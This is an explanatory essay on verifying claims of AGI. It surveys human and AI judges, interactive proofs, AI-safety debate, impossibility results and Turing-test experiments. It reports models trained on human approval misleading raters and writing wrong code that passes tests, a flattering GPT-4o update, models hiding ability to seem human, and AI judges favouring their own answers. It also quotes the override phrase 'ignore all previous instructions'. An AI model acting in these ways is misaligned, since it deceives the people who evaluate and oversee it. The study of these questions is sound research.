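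Dorner and colleagues also measured how many labels an AI judge could save on MMLU and on MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' replies. The saving was less than half in every case except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. All these models are now old, but the theorem does not depend on them. A more general version covers judges that are better than the system they evaluate. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, it can reduce the number of labels needed by at most a factor of four, rather than two, so 1,000 labels could be cut to no fewer than 250.

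The proof applies to human judges as well as machines. Dorner and colleagues point out that the same limit holds for crowdworkers whose majority verdict is less accurate than the system they are judging. The theorem is therefore a reason to seek correct labels, and a reason to prefer human judges only where they can supply those labels. If a system outperforms the experts too, nobody has the correct labels that the correction needs.

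A tester who already knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. If the judge accepts every right answer and misses 60% of errors, a reported accuracy of 92% implies a true accuracy of 80%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) presents a method that estimates accuracy using the rates at which the judge accepts right and wrong answers, and an extension lets those rates differ between kinds of answer. But the rates have to hold for the system under test. A tester who used a 20% miss rate measured on older systems would estimate the true accuracy at 90% instead of 80%.

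### When checking is easier than finding

Dorner and colleagues' theorem matters most when judging an answer is about as hard as producing it, but judging is often much easier. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, and anyone with the map data could check that it visited every place and add up its length. Proving that no shorter route existed was much harder, taking until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer (*Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, Eurasia Review).

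Claims that something does not exist often have no short proof. Interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, can get round this by letting the checker ask questions. The standard example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Giving the relabelling proves that two graphs are isomorphic. Proving that they are not is harder, because it requires showing that no relabelling works. As of March 2026, nobody knew a polynomial-time method for deciding whether two graphs are isomorphic (one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the graphs' size), according to Xiao, Besançon and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Isomorphism*.

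Suppose a powerful but untrustworthy prover says that two large graphs are not isomorphic. The checker proceeds as follows.

1. She secretly flips a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She shuffles the labels on its points and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph she started from.
4. She rejects the claim if he is wrong, and otherwise repeats the test with a new coin flip.

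If the graphs are not isomorphic, the prover can work out which one the checker shuffled and will always answer correctly. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled graph is a copy of both, so he can only guess how the coin landed. His chance of guessing correctly in all k rounds is 1 in 2<sup>k</sup>. That is 1 in 1,024 after 10 rounds and about 1 in a million after 20, so the checker can test his claim without solving the problem herself.

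Later work showed that a limited checker can use conversations like this to verify any claim in PSPACE, a very large class of problems. These are the problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computation takes.

### Shieber's reading of the Turing test

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, compares Turing's game to an interactive proof, with the machine as the prover and the human judge as the checker. No set of conversations can logically guarantee that the machine would do well in others, but if the judge samples conversations at random, the chance of being fooled shrinks very quickly as the number of conversations grows.

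Shieber supposes that a machine has a general capacity for conversation if it would respond sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations. The judge tries k of them at random and passes the machine if it responds sensibly in more than three quarters of those. A machine without the capacity passes with probability below e<sup>−k/16</sup>, which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10<sup>27</sup> for 1,000. Moving the thresholds changes how many conversations the judge needs, but the probability of error still falls exponentially as the judge tries more.

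Shieber uses this to answer Block's objection to the Turing test, which imagines a machine that looks up its replies in a stored list of conversations. He estimates that the universe can hold at most about 10<sup>120</sup> bits of information and generously rounds this up to 10<sup>200</sup>. English carries roughly one bit per character, so a conversation of about 670 characters, or 140 words (less than a minute of speech), has more possible versions than any physical machine could store. A machine that does well in random conversations longer than this must be doing something other than looking up complete replies. Shieber accepts that Block's machine is logically possible and claims only to have answered this one objection.

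He also says that he is drawing an analogy rather than giving a formal proof. In the graph game the checker knows the right reply because she flipped the coin, but a judge in a Turing test must rely on her own sense of what is sensible. No one has defined the set of all possible conversations in a way that would let the judge draw from it at random.

The comparison does explain why a published demonstration proves less than it seems to. Anyone could write a convincing transcript of the graph game without knowing whether the graphs differ, because the checker knows the correct reply before she asks each question. Only she can be sure that her coin flips were random and secret. Similarly, a judge could keep a conversation to topics that a machine handles well, and the transcript would still impress outsiders. Shieber calls this a "cooked demo". Readers of a company's test results therefore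 need a reason to trust that whoever chose the questions did so fairly and kept them secret.

A machine can also pass a Turing test by borrowing someone else's ability. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, describes a machine that is the subject of one test and the judge of another at the same time, and relays questions and replies between them. Block describes a chess player who faces two grandmasters and copies each one's moves against the other. A judge who sees only the moves might think the player is a genius.

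### Debate before a limited judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using two opposing AI systems instead of a single prover. Both answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each benefits from exposing the other's mistakes.

"AI Safety via Debate" examines how much debate between two AI systems could help a judge by replacing the judge with a computer program that must finish in polynomial time. On its own, the program can answer only questions that are easy to solve. If one AI system supplies an answer with evidence, the program can also handle questions whose answers are easy to check. A second system that attacks the evidence lets the program answer harder questions, as does each later exchange. If the number of exchanges can grow polynomially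 with the size of the question, and both systems play perfectly, the program can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 primes below one million. The true number is 78,498, but the judge has no time to count them. Alice must also say how many lie in each half of the range. Her two figures have to add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong, and her opponent Bob points out which. She then does the same for the two halves of that range, and they continue until a single number is left, after about 20 steps. The judge only has to check Alice's addition at each step and test whether the last number is prime. If Alice had given the true count, Bob would have had no false figure to point out.

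*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the judge can reach a verdict by reading only part of the debate. For any problem that an efficient debate can decide, inspecting a number of places in the transcript that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size is enough, so doubling the size adds only a fixed amount of reading.

Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only", since no practical AI system could solve every problem in PSPACE. They also ran a small experiment with an image classifier as the judge, which saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. When two AI debaters chose which pixels to reveal, the classifier's accuracy with six pixels rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters could pick misleading pixels but could not fake them, which made the judge's task much easier than weighing a verbal argument.

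### What changes with open-ended questions

The prime-counting debate ends with a question the judge can answer with certainty, but many debates would not. If Alice says that a research plan is promising and Bob says its third step will fail, they may eventually reduce their disagreement to a forecast about one experiment. Unless somebody runs the experiment, the judge still has to guess. Irving and colleagues make the same point with the example of a coin flip, which nobody can usefully debate if the result is never revealed.

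Counting is also convenient because a total can be false only if one of its parts is false. But an argument can mislead even when every statement in it is true, for instance by leaving out the one fact that matters. Bob can win by supplying that fact, but only if he knows it and the judge understands why it matters. If Alice and Bob are copies of the same model, they may have the same blind spot, and Bob will then not challenge Alice's error. Shared errors can therefore undermine a debate just as they undermine a single AI judge.

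Debate relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues call their central claim. They say that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question, so testing it requires trials with human judges. The claim is easiest to believe for games like Go, where two strong players can settle who should win by playing, and a novice can count the score. But few problems naturally take the form of a game with one winner and one loser, as *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes.

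A claim of general intelligence is open-ended in most of these ways. People can break it down into abilities and test each one, but a debate about whether the list is complete, or how much each ability should count, doesn't end in something a judge can check, such as whether a number is prime.

### Impossibility results

Some authors argue that certain kinds of verification are impossible for anyone. The oldest result they use is Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. It states that no algorithm can determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does.

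An agent could answer arithmetic questions correctly while running some other program in the background, and start giving wrong answers only if that program finishes. Anyone who could always tell whether such an agent will stay correct could also tell whether any given program will ever finish. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program.

In *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, Jilk (2016) applies the theorem to AI agents. He represents a standard of conduct as a set of acceptable histories, each a sequence of the agent's perceptions and actions. He shows that no general automated procedure can decide whether an agent will always meet the standard. Proofs about particular agents are still possible. An agent that never does anything, for example, is easy to prove harmless. But the developer would have to redo the proof after each change to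 the code, and for a system that learns, the proof would have to cover everything it might experience.

Jilk contrasts automated checking with "manual proof", but a team that follows a written procedure is also carrying out an algorithm, so Rice's theorem applies to the procedure whether people or computers follow it. People would escape the theorem only if they had insight that no algorithm could reproduce, and nobody has shown that they do. A person or a machine may still find a proof for one particular system.

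The theorem is also less of an obstacle to checking a claim of AGI than it first appears, because it concerns certainty about every possible program, usually over an unlimited range of inputs. Anyone can find out whether one system scores at least 80% on a fixed set of 10,000 questions by running the test and marking it. Sampling can reduce uncertainty about how the system will behave on other questions, but cannot remove it.

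Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, takes a stricter view. He writes about proving that an AI system is safe, but Rice's theorem applies equally to other properties of behaviour. Melo and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by building only AI systems that are finite and guaranteed to halt. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that someone could then check one fixed system in principle, although the work might take impossibly long. But he objects that the certificate would not cover whatever the system became after it modified itself. He proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a property will survive the next modification. People or machines certifying a system that keeps changing would therefore need to test it again.

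He also argues that a second AI cannot solve the problem by supervising the first, because a supervisor able to audit a general system would itself be general and need auditing. This argument is a version of Yampolskiy's regress, so it also applies to human supervisors and rules out only certainty.

In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) prove an impossibility result that is closer to the ordinary work of judging answers. They consider a supervisor who sees only a model's text and has a limited budget for checking it. Suppose someone asks what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. The model should report the conclusion if the study exists and decline to answer if it doesn't. A model given only the question must behave the same way in both cases, so it cannot be reliably honest in both.

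Giving the model access to documents could let it tell the worlds apart, but the supervisor may still be unable to. If looking up the study would exceed the supervisor's budget, a true report and a plausible invention look identical to the supervisor and earn the same reward. Training on that reward cannot teach the model when to answer and when to decline. Adding judges does not help if each sees only what the previous one passed on. Mason and Anand state that the supervisor may be "human, automated, or hybrid", so replacing an AI judge with a person who has the same text and budget does not remove the limit.

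The result is close to a truism, because nobody can distinguish two things that look exactly alike. How much it matters depends on how often invented answers are indistinguishable from true ones. Mason and Anand's own experiments suggest that the text often contains some clue. They gave four small language models 200 questions, half of which had no answer. Without checking, accuracy was 75.8%. Checking 30% of the answers, chosen by length because invented answers tended to be longer, raised it to 87.6%. Choosing the answers instead by a measure of the model's uncertainty over each word, which the text alone does not reveal, raised it to 90.2%. But this measure was misleading for citations, where the models were more certain of invented references than of real ones.

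The impossibility result does not apply to a supervisor who can see more than the text or who has the resources to check it. An expert who knows the field may recognise at once that there is no Dr Yamamoto, and an AI assistant with a search tool may find out in seconds. Machine help can therefore make a check feasible for a human judge. The judge still has to be able to open the sources the assistant finds, because otherwise the assistant's report that the study exists is just more text to take on trust.

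## Experiments on human judges

To measure how well people judge machines, experimenters need a question whose answer they already know. In Turing's game, they know which participant is the machine. The game tests only how closely a machine resembles a person, but it shows what people notice and miss when they can judge only from a conversation.

### Machines that seemed more human than people

Jones and Bergen ran the best-known modern version of the game in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). They released their first results in 2025 and added a longer experiment to the paper published in May 2026. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes. The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 paid online workers, who took turns as judge and as the human witness. The analysis covered 1,023 games, which had a median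 length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

Some models received only background information, such as recent news, and a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human. Others also received the persona of a rather introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human. Judges who could not tell the two apart would pick the machine 50% of the time.

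| System | Students | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

ELIZA is the imitation psychiatrist from the 1960s that Block discussed. Jones and Bergen included it as a control, because judges who guessed at random would have picked it as the human half the time. The actual judges picked it much less often, so most of them were paying attention. Some who chose ELIZA had a reason, such as thinking that an AI would not be so rude.

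GPT-4.5's 73% is more surprising than a tie would have been, because it means judges usually chose the model over the real person. Jones and Bergen argue that judges compare each witness with a mental picture of how people and AI systems behave, and that GPT-4.5 fitted the picture of a person better than most real people did. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

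Adding judges averages out individual mistakes but amplifies an error of this kind, which most judges share. If each of nine judges independently had a 73% chance of picking the machine, the majority would pick it about 93% of the time.

### Why style outweighed reasoning

Judges made small talk in 61% of games, and in 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often cited the witness's writing style (27%), such as a typo, or the flow of the conversation (23%), and some wrote only that they could tell.

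The judges' most common approaches were less effective than some rarer ones. Asking about the weather or about human experiences worked worst, perhaps because a model's training text contains many descriptions of experiences such as being in love. Judges did best when they typed nonsense or tried a trick command such as "ignore all previous instructions". However, few did either, and those who did may simply have been better judges.

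Reasoning was a poor guide to which witness was human because machines now reason so well. One of the most reliable reasons for judging a witness human was that the witness didn't know something any AI should know. To pass, a model therefore has to hide some of its ability. Benjamin Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, and that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, which reports an earlier version of the test with one conversation at a time, also attributes success more to style and social manner than to intelligence as traditionally understood.

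This limits the game's usefulness for checking a claim of AGI. A judge may correctly identify the machine because it knows too much, which is evidence in favour of its intelligence.

### Longer and stricter games

Judges have done far better in some other versions. In *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) set no time limit, and 36 of 37 judges identified GPT-4 Turbo. For comparison, they also ran the game Turing used to introduce his idea, in which a man pretends to be a woman, and only 16 of 37 judges identified the man. Turing asked whether judges would be wrong as often with a machine as with the man, and in this experiment they were wrong far less often with the machine.

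The games against the machine lasted 14 minutes on average, but Temtsin and colleagues found no significant link between the length of a game and the judge's accuracy. *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) nevertheless cites the experiment as evidence that longer conversations help. The instructions to the model may explain more of the judges' accuracy than the length of the games does. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to answer in formal language and in no more than two sentences, almost the opposite of the slangy persona that worked so well for GPT-4.5.

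Jones and Bergen tested the effect of time by making every game last 15 minutes. In 396 games with 205 new participants, the median conversation grew to 22 messages. Judges picked GPT-5 over the human 59% of the time and Llama 56%, both with the persona, but ELIZA only 17%. Tripling the time did not let them recognise the better machines. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) also found that length had no significant effect when people read simulated group discussions. Hours of questioning by experts, which some proposed tests require, might still expose more.

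The longest games took place in Finland and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to be easier to identify in Finnish, because models are trained on relatively little Finnish and the everyday language differs considerably from the formal one. Of the judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. With so few games, the true accuracy of judges who reached a decision could be anywhere from about 35% to 68%, so they may have had some modest ability to spot the machine. Judges also asked only about five questions each, so the games were a less thorough test than their length suggests.

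Judges did worst when they trusted their knowledge of their own language and decided by slang, grammar or colloquial phrasing. They were then wrong more often than right, by 35 percentage points. One judge took the machine for a human partly because it had left out a comma and used a colloquial word form. Judges who looked for known habits and limits of language models were right more often than wrong, by 29 percentage points, but they tried this only 24 times.

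Segersven and Henttonen also had the model write its own persona from the instructions given to the human players. Bergen had said that earlier models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out how to do so. ChatGPT 5.2 managed this too, helped only by an instruction to match the length of the human's answer.

Better incentives may improve judging, but the evidence does not separate their effect from that of other changes to the test. In the simple version of Rahimov and colleagues' test, participants chatted with one partner for two minutes. In the enhanced version, they had to pass a quiz on the instructions, chatted with a person and a machine side by side for five minutes, and could double their pay of 50 cents by answering correctly. Accuracy rose from 44% to 71% when the model had a persona, and from 68% to 93% when it had none.

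Since everything changed at once, the bonus may have contributed a lot or nothing. Also, the single partner in the simple version was always a machine, so anyone who answered "AI" out of general suspicion was right. The model, Llama 3.2 1B, was very small even by the standards of the time. Still, the experiment shows that a careless set-up can make a weak machine look convincing.

Judges who know the person a machine imitates do not find it easy to tell the two apart. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a system from ten years of one author's private messages and had it chat with the author's friends and colleagues alongside the real author. These judges picked the author in 13 of 20 rounds, a result that guessing could easily produce. When a friend impersonating the author took the author's place, judges preferred the system in 7 of 10 rounds. The samples are too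 small to establish much else.

### Telltale signs that people overlook

A judge can fail to tell a machine's text from a person's for two reasons. The texts may no longer differ, in which case no judge could do better, or they may differ in ways that the judge overlooks. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, designed an experiment to separate the two. They gave 3,824 people a short story about something like deception or irony, with two correct answers to a question about it. A person had written one answer, and GPT-4 or GPT-5 had written the other. They asked some participants to pick the human's answer and others to pick the machine's, and each participant chose only once.

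People found GPT-5 harder to spot than GPT-4. Their sensitivity score, where 0 means guessing, fell from 1.36 with GPT-4 to 0.77 with GPT-5 when they looked for the machine's answer, and from 1.10 to 0.27 when they looked for the human's. A simple statistical model using 12 text features, such as length, punctuation and typos, still distinguished human answers from GPT-4's with 98% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 92.5%.

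Much of the fault therefore lay with the readers. GPT-4's answers had been recognisable because they were long. GPT-5's answers were about as long as people's but had denser punctuation and fewer typos. Readers still gave substantial weight to length, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that these readers were relying on habits formed with older models.

GPT-4 had done worse than people as a judge, but GPT-5 did much better, scoring about 2 in both tasks. However, people's explanations matched the cues that had actually swayed them better than GPT-5's did. GPT-5's explanations might list detail as a sign of a machine when its choices showed the reverse. This is some reason to prefer a human judge when accurate explanations matter, even if GPT-5's verdicts are more often right.

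### Approval without correctness

Checking a claim of AGI would mostly involve judging how good an answer is, whoever wrote it. Judges may mistake a fluent, confident answer for a correct one. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo varied how assertively language models answered and asked crowdworkers to look for errors. The crowdworkers were less likely to notice factual errors in the assertive answers.

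Training a model on human approval can make its mistakes harder for people to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models this way and then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to check the models' answers. The training made the answers more convincing but no more correct. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and 18 points for programming tasks. After the training, some of the programs were harder to read, and some were wrong but passed the simple tests people wrote for them.

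This is strong evidence against relying on a human panel's impressions of a system trained on human approval. It does not show that people would do as badly if they had several days or could try out the answers.

The models in both experiments are now obsolete, but newer models have had the same problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that was so flattering that it was unreliable, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts. OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), reports that two groups of human judges disagreed before the launch. Users who tried the new version liked it, while some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, and OpenAI went with the users.

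*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* cites 2024 research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched what the user already believed. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the conditions under which such preferences in the training data change a model's behaviour.

### How often experts disagree

Experts judging the same work can reach different verdicts. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading conference on AI research, sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer et al., 2023) reports that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 23% of these papers. A 2014 run of the experiment gave similar results.

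The two committees agreed on the other 77% of papers, mostly by rejecting them. If each committee accepts about a quarter of the papers, Cohen's kappa is only about 0.4. Beygelzimer and colleagues estimate that roughly half of the accepted papers would be different if the conference repeated the process. People with this kind of expertise would be obvious candidates for a panel judging claims of AGI, which are less well defined than conference papers.

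People can apply criteria inconsistently even when they wrote the criteria themselves. Segersven and Henttonen devised five categories for how their Finnish judges reached decisions, then each sorted all 178 decisions separately. They disagreed on 69 (39%), with a kappa of 0.46. They settled the differences by discussion, but this does not show that the categories they agreed on were correct.

When raters disagree, the verdict depends on which raters are included. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two datasets of human ratings used to train AI systems. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict about harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a scale of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often have no settled opinion on such questions and make one up when asked.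 If so, adding more raters gives a more precise average of answers that may not mean much. People asked to rate a system's "general intelligence" from 0 to 100 could well have no settled opinion either.

### Voting by the public

The website LM Arena has collected human judgements on a much larger scale than any laboratory. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one, or marks them as tied or both bad. The site turns the votes into a ranking. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site had counted more than 240,000 votes from about 90,000 people by January 2024. Because visitors bring their own requests, developers cannot prepare by memorising a fixed test. But a vote records only which answer a visitor preferred, and the visitor may be unable to tell whether that answer is true.

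Singh and colleagues (2025) criticised the ranking in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models on the site before releasing Llama 4. A company that can test many versions and publish only the best score benefits from luck. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by random error, the top score would be about two standard errors too high on average. Data from the site also helps developers learn what voters like. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received around a fifth of all this data, while 83 models with openly available weights had received less than a third between them.

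LM Arena replied that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that it was not unfair if one company chose to submit more models than another. This reasonably answers the charge of favouritism, but a company that picks the best of many scores still has a statistical advantage. Removing that advantage requires a fresh set of votes on the chosen version.

In April 2025, a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation reached second place on LM Arena's leaderboard. The version Meta released to the public later ranked 32nd. LM Arena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and published more than 2,000 of the contests. Many of the answers voters preferred were long, chatty and full of emojis.

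LM Arena had already begun to offer rankings that adjust for length and formatting, which changed the positions of some models. These adjustments work only for features that someone has thought to measure. Confident falsehoods have no typical length, so the votes remain weak evidence of what a system can do, though they are good evidence of what people like to read.

### Experience and feedback

Experience with AI can make people much better at recognizing AI-generated text. In the first experiment of *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), five people who often used language models for writing detected 92.7% of AI-generated articles and wrongly flagged 3.3% of human-written ones. Four people without that experience flagged 56.7% of the AI-generated articles and 52.5% of the human-written ones, which is close to guessing. The sample of nine people is small, but the gap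 between the two groups is very large.

By contrast, Jones and Bergen found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots predicted how well their judges did. The results may differ because an article contains much more text than eight short messages, and because people may learn more about how a model writes by writing with it than by chatting with it. Zhao and colleagues' results fall in between. Frequent chatbot users relied on better cues when they looked for the machine's answer, but not when they looked for the human's.

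A relevant degree seems to help judges less than this kind of practice. Gajewska (2025), in *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, showed paintings and AI-generated pictures to 46 master's students with backgrounds in cognitive or computer science. Under some conditions, the students did no better than chance at telling them apart, even though most of the AI-generated pictures came from DALL-E 2, an image generator that newer ones have long since surpassed.

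Telling people when they are wrong improves their judgement most clearly. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 Czech speakers read pairs of texts and tried to pick the one a machine had written. Those told the answer immediately after each choice became more accurate and better at knowing when to doubt themselves. Those who were not told made the most errors when they felt most confident. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants improved over repeated trials at judging when an AI was right, even when its stated confidence was systematically distorted or inverted.

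Feedback requires somebody who knows the right answer, and there are no settled verdicts on general intelligence for a panel to practise on. Software that points out possible errors could help, but the judges would then no longer be working alone. What judges learn from practice also goes out of date. The people who treated a long answer as the sign of a machine were using a rule that worked for GPT-4 but failed for GPT-5.

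## Experiments on AI judges

An AI judge is usually an ordinary language model with a page of instructions. Developers use its verdicts to compare models, train them and select training data, as You, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*.

### From prompt to score

In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) had models mark school essays from 1 to 6. The basic procedure has five steps.

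1. A researcher writes a prompt containing an instruction to grade, a rubric that describes what earns each mark, and the form the reply should take.
2. A program adds the essay question and one essay, then sends everything to the model.
3. The model returns a mark, often with a short explanation.
4. The program does the same for every other essay and combines the marks, usually by averaging them.
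5. The researcher compares the model's marks with those that human experts gave the same essays.

Many benchmarks show the judge two answers and ask which is better. The order of the answers can change the verdict. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that when the order was swapped, GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time and Llama 2 did so 89% of the time. A common remedy is to ask the judge twice, once in each order. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) does this and counts two contradictory verdicts as a tie. If only one verdict is a tie, the other stands. A benchmark can then turn the wins and losses into a ranking, much as chess federations do.

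A judge of this kind can draw only on its prompt and its training. If an agent reports that it has repaired a database, the judge can read the report but can't inspect the database. Some newer judges can run code, open files or search the web before they decide. You et al. compared five of them on three benchmarks and found uneven gains. Those benchmarks mostly measured preferences, though, and extra evidence should help more with other kinds of judgement.

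### How well judges agree with people

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran the largest test of AI judges so far, with 21 models from nine providers and about 541,000 judgments. One of their three benchmarks was MT-Bench, which has 2,391 comparisons between chatbot replies, labelled with experts' preferences. The judges agreed with the experts on 79% to 85% of these comparisons, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.38 to 0.51. Each judge's kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than its raw agreement rate.

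Chance, which Norman and colleagues blame for the fall, can explain only part of it. They put chance agreement at about one third, because there are three possible labels (first reply better, second reply better, or tie). At that rate, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. Ties probably account for the rest of the fall, because the 85% leaves out every comparison the experts called a tie, whereas kappa appears to include them. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a kappa of 0.51, which would correspond to about 67% agreement over all the comparisons. If so, ties and chance each account for roughly half of its 34-point fall. The judges are still less impressive than "85% agreement" suggests, but mainly because they are bad at recognising when people see no difference.

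Kappa can also be zero for a good judge. In the usual version of RewardBench, another of the three benchmarks, the better answer always comes first. A judge that picks the first answer 95% of the time matches 95% of the labels, but it would match just as many by chance, so its kappa is zero. When Norman and colleagues shuffled the order, kappa ranged from 0.62 to 0.90. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out of its main results for a similar reason, since nearly all the labels in its validation sets are the same.

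The highest agreement came on questions with objectively right or wrong answers. On JudgeBench, 350 items that include mathematics and coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the labels 96% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.88. GPT-4o, from 2024, had 67% agreement and a kappa of 0.31. On MT-Bench these three judges were almost level. Its labels record people's preferences, so the lower top scores there may reflect differences of taste as much as faults in the judges. Rankings also varied by benchmark, with Llama 3.3 70B fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the newest judges may do better in normal use.

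A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when asked the same question again, with a reliability of 0.99 out of 1. But it chose the answer in one position 69% of the time, whereas a judge without that bias would choose each position half the time. On JudgeBench, swapping the answers changed its verdict on 37% of items. The same swap changed only 2% of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts. The judges' preference for longer answers, a well-known problem in 2023, had almost disappeared, at least with the one prompt Norman and colleagues used.

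### Verdicts that do not follow the rubric

An AI judge can agree with people without applying the criteria it was given. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges followed their criteria on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests from the public voting site LM Arena. The judges compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict on a five-step scale. If they had followed the rubric, their marks on the five criteria should have largely predicted the overall verdict.

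The AI judges' marks on five criteria often did not account for their overall verdicts. The marks left 26% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts unexplained, and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B when it judged without reasoning first. Most correlations between marks for different criteria were above 0.93, so the five marks may largely reflect a single overall assessment. That might be partly justified, because a good answer is often good in several ways, but a benchmark with such marks provides little separate information about safety or conciseness.

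Arena-Hard Auto then converts the verdicts into a ranking that looks very stable. Feuer and colleagues argue that this hides disorder in the underlying verdicts. Averaging over 500 requests does remove random noise, so the stability itself is real, but it also preserves any preference the judge applies consistently, including one that appears nowhere in the rubric. The four judges were small or old even in 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The check takes little work, and anyone who publishes a rubric-based score could report the result.

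### Judges that mark their own answers

People who call AI judging circular are often concerned that a model will favour its own work. Panickssery and colleagues provided the best-known evidence of this. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then asked each model to choose between its own summary and one by another model or a person, with neither labelled. The models tended to choose their own. Quality alone cannot explain this, because when two models judge the same pair and each chooses its own summary, at least one must be wrong.

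The models could also recognise their own writing to some extent. GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those of others 73.5% of the time. Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, and the better the models became at this, the more they favoured their own summaries. This pattern suggests that recognition causes the preference, but Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that it is not proof.

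A strong model may favour its own answers because they are better. To distinguish this from bias, Chen and colleagues used mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks, where a program could check the answers, and looked at pairs with one right and one wrong answer. When Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was right 97% of the time, so most of its self-preference was justified. A judge is most needed when the model's own answer is wrong and the other model's is right. Such cases were rare because the model seldom got a problem wrong, but in them it still chose its own answer 86% of the time.

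Even the 86% does not prove favouritism, because a model that fails a problem is likely to be bad at judging answers to it, whoever wrote them. To control for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took questions a judge had got wrong, replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer, and measured how often the judge chose the replacement. They counted as self-preference only the difference between that rate and the rate at which the judge chose its own wrong answers.

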